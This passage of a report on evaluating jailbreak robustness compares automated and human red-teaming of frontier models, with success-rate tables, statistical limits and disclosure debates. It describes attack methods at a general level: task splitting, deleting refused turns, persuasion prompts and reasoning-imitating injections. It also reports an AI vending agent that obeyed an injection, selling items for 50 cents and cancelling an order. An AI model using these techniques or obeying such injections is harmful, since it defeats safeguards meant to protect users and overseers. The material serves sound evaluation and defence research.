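Anthropic's second test, rewind-attacker, does involve a search. The attacker is a language model without safeguards, instructed to act like a human red-teamer. It may call the target up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block a message, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Its goals are cyberattacks, such as simulated ransomware, inside an isolated computer environment. A program checks whether the attack worked, so a reply that only sounds harmful doesn't count as a success. After eight runs per model, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable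 5.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Another, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker called Shade, trained on varied red-teaming strategies that include techniques from Gray Swan's public contests. Gray Swan ran Shade on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Shade got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

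OpenAI combines similar methods. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing by its own staff and outsiders, and new rounds of attacks by its latest automated red-teamers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates jailbreak tests that use fixed prompts from multi-turn ones. It also includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute of the model's alignment and of how well its reasoning can be monitored. Those evaluations mainly examine what the model might do of its own accord, rather than what a user can make it do, which is what jailbreak tests measure.

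### Checking that a new version is no worse

Developers also test new models against old jailbreaks. Software engineers call this regression testing, because it checks whether an update has brought back a fault. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

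These tests are easy to repeat and compare, but like any fixed set of attacks, they don't show how a system handles attacks outside the set. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking it mattered because the technique had prompted US export controls on the models, but the figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other techniques. OpenAI helps to fill this gap in its own regression tests by running new rounds of automated attacks on Astra.

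A newer model can also be easier to jailbreak than an older one. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals, using the open-source tool HackAgent. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged it harmful. Two attacks, the tree search TAP and a single message that applies a human persuasion technique, ran in full against all three models.

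| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst against both attacks. However, Franco tested it some months after the others, with a different attacker model and a different model scoring replies during the tree search.

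The new scorer could explain much of the difference in the TAP results. The five judges confirmed 59.9% of the successes that the first scorer had flagged on Fable 5, and 93.8% of those that the second had flagged on Fable 5.1. That works out to about 656 goals flagged by the first scorer and 730 by the second. Fable 5.1 therefore had only about 11% more successes than Fable 5 before the judges' review, but 74% more after it. The first scorer was more lenient, so it may have stopped some searches on Fable 5 too early, as lenient judges may have done in MT-JailBench.

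The judges confirmed 33 successes for the persuasion attack on Fable 5 and 597 on Fable 5.1. The change of scorer can't explain this difference, because the attack sends one message and uses no feedback. The new attacker model may have written more persuasive messages, but Anthropic's own tests also point to a weakness in Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. With the claude.ai system prompt, both rates were about 99.5%. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more willing to accept a justification for a harmful request, such as an academic purpose.

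Franco argues that at millions of interactions a day, success rates like these would produce a steady stream of harmful replies. But the rates apply to deliberate attacks, and most conversations aren't attacks. The expected number of harmful replies depends on how many people try to jailbreak the model and how often, which the study doesn't measure.

Outside researchers also struggle to keep up with releases. Franco gave up running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later.

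### The same attack on different models

Each developer chooses its own goals, attackers and scoring rules, so nobody can use their published figures to rank models from different companies. Wei and colleagues tested six models under one protocol, with 159 HarmBench goals and five-turn conversations. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the messages and GPT-4o scored the replies, and only the maximum score of 5 counted as a success.

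| Target | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The newer models differ widely in robustness. X-Teaming succeeded more than three times as often on Gemini 3.8 Flash as on GPT-5.6 Luna, a difference much too large to be chance. Smaller differences are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse-Glimmer differ by only two goals out of 159, and the true success rate on Luna could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. The ranking also depends on the attack, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Qwen3 against X-Teaming but slightly better against ActorBreaker.

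The low scores partly reflect a weak test. The attacker model dates from 2024, and Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers usually do worse against more capable targets. The attacker also had only five turns, and Luna's rate more than doubled when failed attacks could continue from a shortened history. Wei and colleagues didn't test the most capable models of 2026, such as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Franco's figures for Fable 5.1 aren't comparable, because they come from different attacks, goals and judges.

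### PyRIT, Petri and AJAR

Comparisons like this are easier when testers can run the same code. Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, provides reusable parts for automated red teaming, including a version of Crescendo. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, is designed to test agents. Its auditor model talks to the target and can give it simulated tools, such as a file system or an email account. Petri runs on Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's general framework for testing models.

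In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) connected the two kinds of tool by turning Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming into services that an auditor agent can call from Petri. The services can plan an attack, write the next message or score a reply. The auditor decides what stays in the conversation that the target sees.

In the detective-novel example, the auditor asks the Crescendo service for a question and sends it to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses, the auditor can delete the exchange and ask the service for another question. The auditor can also give the chatbot a simulated tool for searching the novel's manuscript and check whether the chatbot tries to use it to find the murderer. The tool doesn't have to return real text, so the auditor can observe an attempt at a dangerous action without letting it succeed.

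Dou and Yang tested AJAR with 200 HarmBench goals, using DeepSeek V3.2 as the auditor and Llama-3.1-8B as the target. X-Teaming succeeded on 65.0% of goals in its original form and 76.0% in AJAR. Crescendo succeeded on 87.5% in PyRIT and 91.0% in AJAR.

The first difference is fairly convincing. AJAR succeeded on 47 goals where the original X-Teaming failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. For Crescendo, the split between AJAR and PyRIT was 22 to 15, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. AJAR therefore appears to reproduce Crescendo about as well as PyRIT does, but these results don't show that it is better.

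Dou and Yang credit AJAR's gain over the original X-Teaming to deleting failed exchanges, since 36 of the 47 extra successes included at least one deletion. This is suggestive, but harder goals lead to more refusals, and so to more deletions, whether or not deleting helps. Running AJAR with deletion switched off would be a better test.

Their results with simulated tools matter more for agents:

| Attack | Text only | With tools |
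|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% |

Giving the target tools made the first two attacks much less successful. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt a gradual build-up by filling the context with technical output. ActorAttack's small rise could be chance, because tools made it succeed on 42 goals where it had failed without them, and fail on 32 where it had succeeded. Even so, 74 of its 200 results changed. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that resists a jailbreak in chat will also resist it as an agent, or that the same goals will be risky in both settings.

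### Automated attackers as a source of training data

OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to train its models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company built to find successful prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will obey them. The victim is the agent's user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker.

OpenAI trained the attacker GPT-Red together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded when it made a defender fail. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing to do anything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It used about as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

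An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do much better, just as practice against GPT-OSS-20B made a jailbreak attacker far more successful against that model. OpenAI reports that continuing to train attackers has revealed new threats that work on existing models, so it expects to repeat the process with each generation.

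### People and automated attackers

In 2024, people were clearly better than automated systems at some kinds of jailbreaking. Scale AI's red-teamers, whose 537 conversations Ha and colleagues later compressed into single prompts, often beat defences that had stopped nearly all automated attacks. But the automated attacks used single prompts, so the red-teamers also had the advantage of a conversation.

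More recent comparisons have produced conflicting results. Human testers did better than an automated search in the trials by Nasr and colleagues, but in OpenAI's test of prompt injections on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes the result more impressive, but GPT-5.1 had not yet been trained against this family of attackers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts either side made. A trained attacker can try far more messages than a person, so part of its advantage may come from making more attempts.

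People can also change the plan in ways that an automated test may not allow. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours red teaming Fable 5.1 on tasks that required a working exploit for a publicly known software flaw. Its testers reported 11 possible successes. One fixed the flaw, which Anthropic's policy allowed. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall goal. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one only by using a second, less capable model to supply the parts that turned the material into an attack.

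Fable 5.1's safeguards had blocked requests that stated the goal openly, so dividing the task helped the testers get past them. It's less clear that Fable 5.1 made the exploits possible, because Anthropic expects less capable models to do about as well without its help. A tester could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, but none of Fable 5.1's answers.

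Many "human" tests probably include much automation. According to SC Media, participants in a public bounty programme for Fable 5, the previous version, made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. That is one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests many used scripts. Trajectory Labs' testers averaged a similar rate on Fable 5.1, about 88 requests an hour. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks, both fairly simple and dual-use.

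In Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, university teams built automated attackers that held conversations with coding assistants that rival teams had tried to make safe. The contest ran over several rounds, so both sides could respond to what the other had done, which most published defence trials don't allow.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an automated attacker makes 200 independent attempts on a chatbot and none succeeds. The chatbot may still have a weakness that the test missed by luck. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

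$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 attempts, the limit is about 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, a test this size would have found at least one success more than 95% of the time. Shade did not get Fable 5.1 to usefully answer any of Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions, so the limit for that test is 3%.

An upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate may still be too high. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a chance of success just below that limit, would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

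The attempts must also be independent. Anthropic's tests on influence operations use 160 conversations but only 16 scenarios. If all 160 had gone well, the formula would give a limit of 1.9%. But conversations from the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would contain only 16 independent results, and the limit would be 17%. Testers also can't count every message as an attempt, because messages in one attack depend on each other. Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests are therefore far fewer independent trials than that.

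Even a well-measured limit applies only to the attack and goals tested. Franco made 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 with fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play, and only 0.17% succeeded. On the same model, tree search succeeded on 8.52% of goals. A tester who used only the disguises could have concluded, with very little statistical uncertainty, that the model was almost impossible to jailbreak. The limit also holds only if the judge recognises every success. If the judge missed one in five successes, the 1.5% limit would rise to about 1.9%.

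### Which jailbreaks count

Academic studies usually count a jailbreak as soon as a judge finds one reply harmful enough, while developers often want to know how much damage the technique could do. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily other people could find or obtain it. A critical jailbreak would be severe on all four counts, and Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

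This is compatible with Franco's 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks of the same model, because the two results measure different things. Franco counted harmful replies in ten categories, including misinformation and bad financial advice, while Anthropic's severity ratings cover offensive cybersecurity.

The difference can also lead to public disputes. Kovacs reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Fable 5's safeguards may have contributed to the confusion about which model produced the outputs, because Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 answer when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request. Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, so an outside panel with access to the full transcripts and the records of which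 model replied could settle such disputes more convincingly.

### Legal duties and publication

Adversarial testing is also a legal duty under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry it out and document it. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, lists red teaming as an accepted evaluation method. Under the code, providers should also have safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the code and California's law on frontier AI.

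Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate. A fixed limit would be hard to enforce fairly, because a company could meet it by choosing a weaker attack, goals that are easier for the model to refuse, or a stricter judge. Regulators can learn more from the test's budget, the target's safeguards and the judge's error rates, which let another team repeat the test.

Publishing attack code makes a test much easier to repeat, but it can also help people who want to misuse a model. Dou and Yang acknowledge this risk but published AJAR's code, arguing that it uses attacks that were already public and that its simulated tools prevent real damage during testing. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that nobody else can use the abilities it trained into the model. As a result, outsiders can't check GPT-Red's results or try it on other companies' models.

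The case for publishing code is strongest when the method is already known. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that capable reasoning models can run jailbreaks from written instructions, so withholding another program that does the same may prevent little harm. Withholding code would also have made controlled comparisons such as MT-JailBench much harder. The weights of a trained attacker are riskier to publish, because they let someone with no skill in jailbreaking benefit from a long and expensive search.

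A developer can often block a working prompt on its own service after receiving a private report, and the researcher can publish the details later. OpenAI handled one of GPT-Red's discoveries in roughly this way. GPT-Red had made an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office sell expensive items for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws to those responsible for the machine, and new safeguards were being tested when it described the attack. Private reporting works less well for models with public weights, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.
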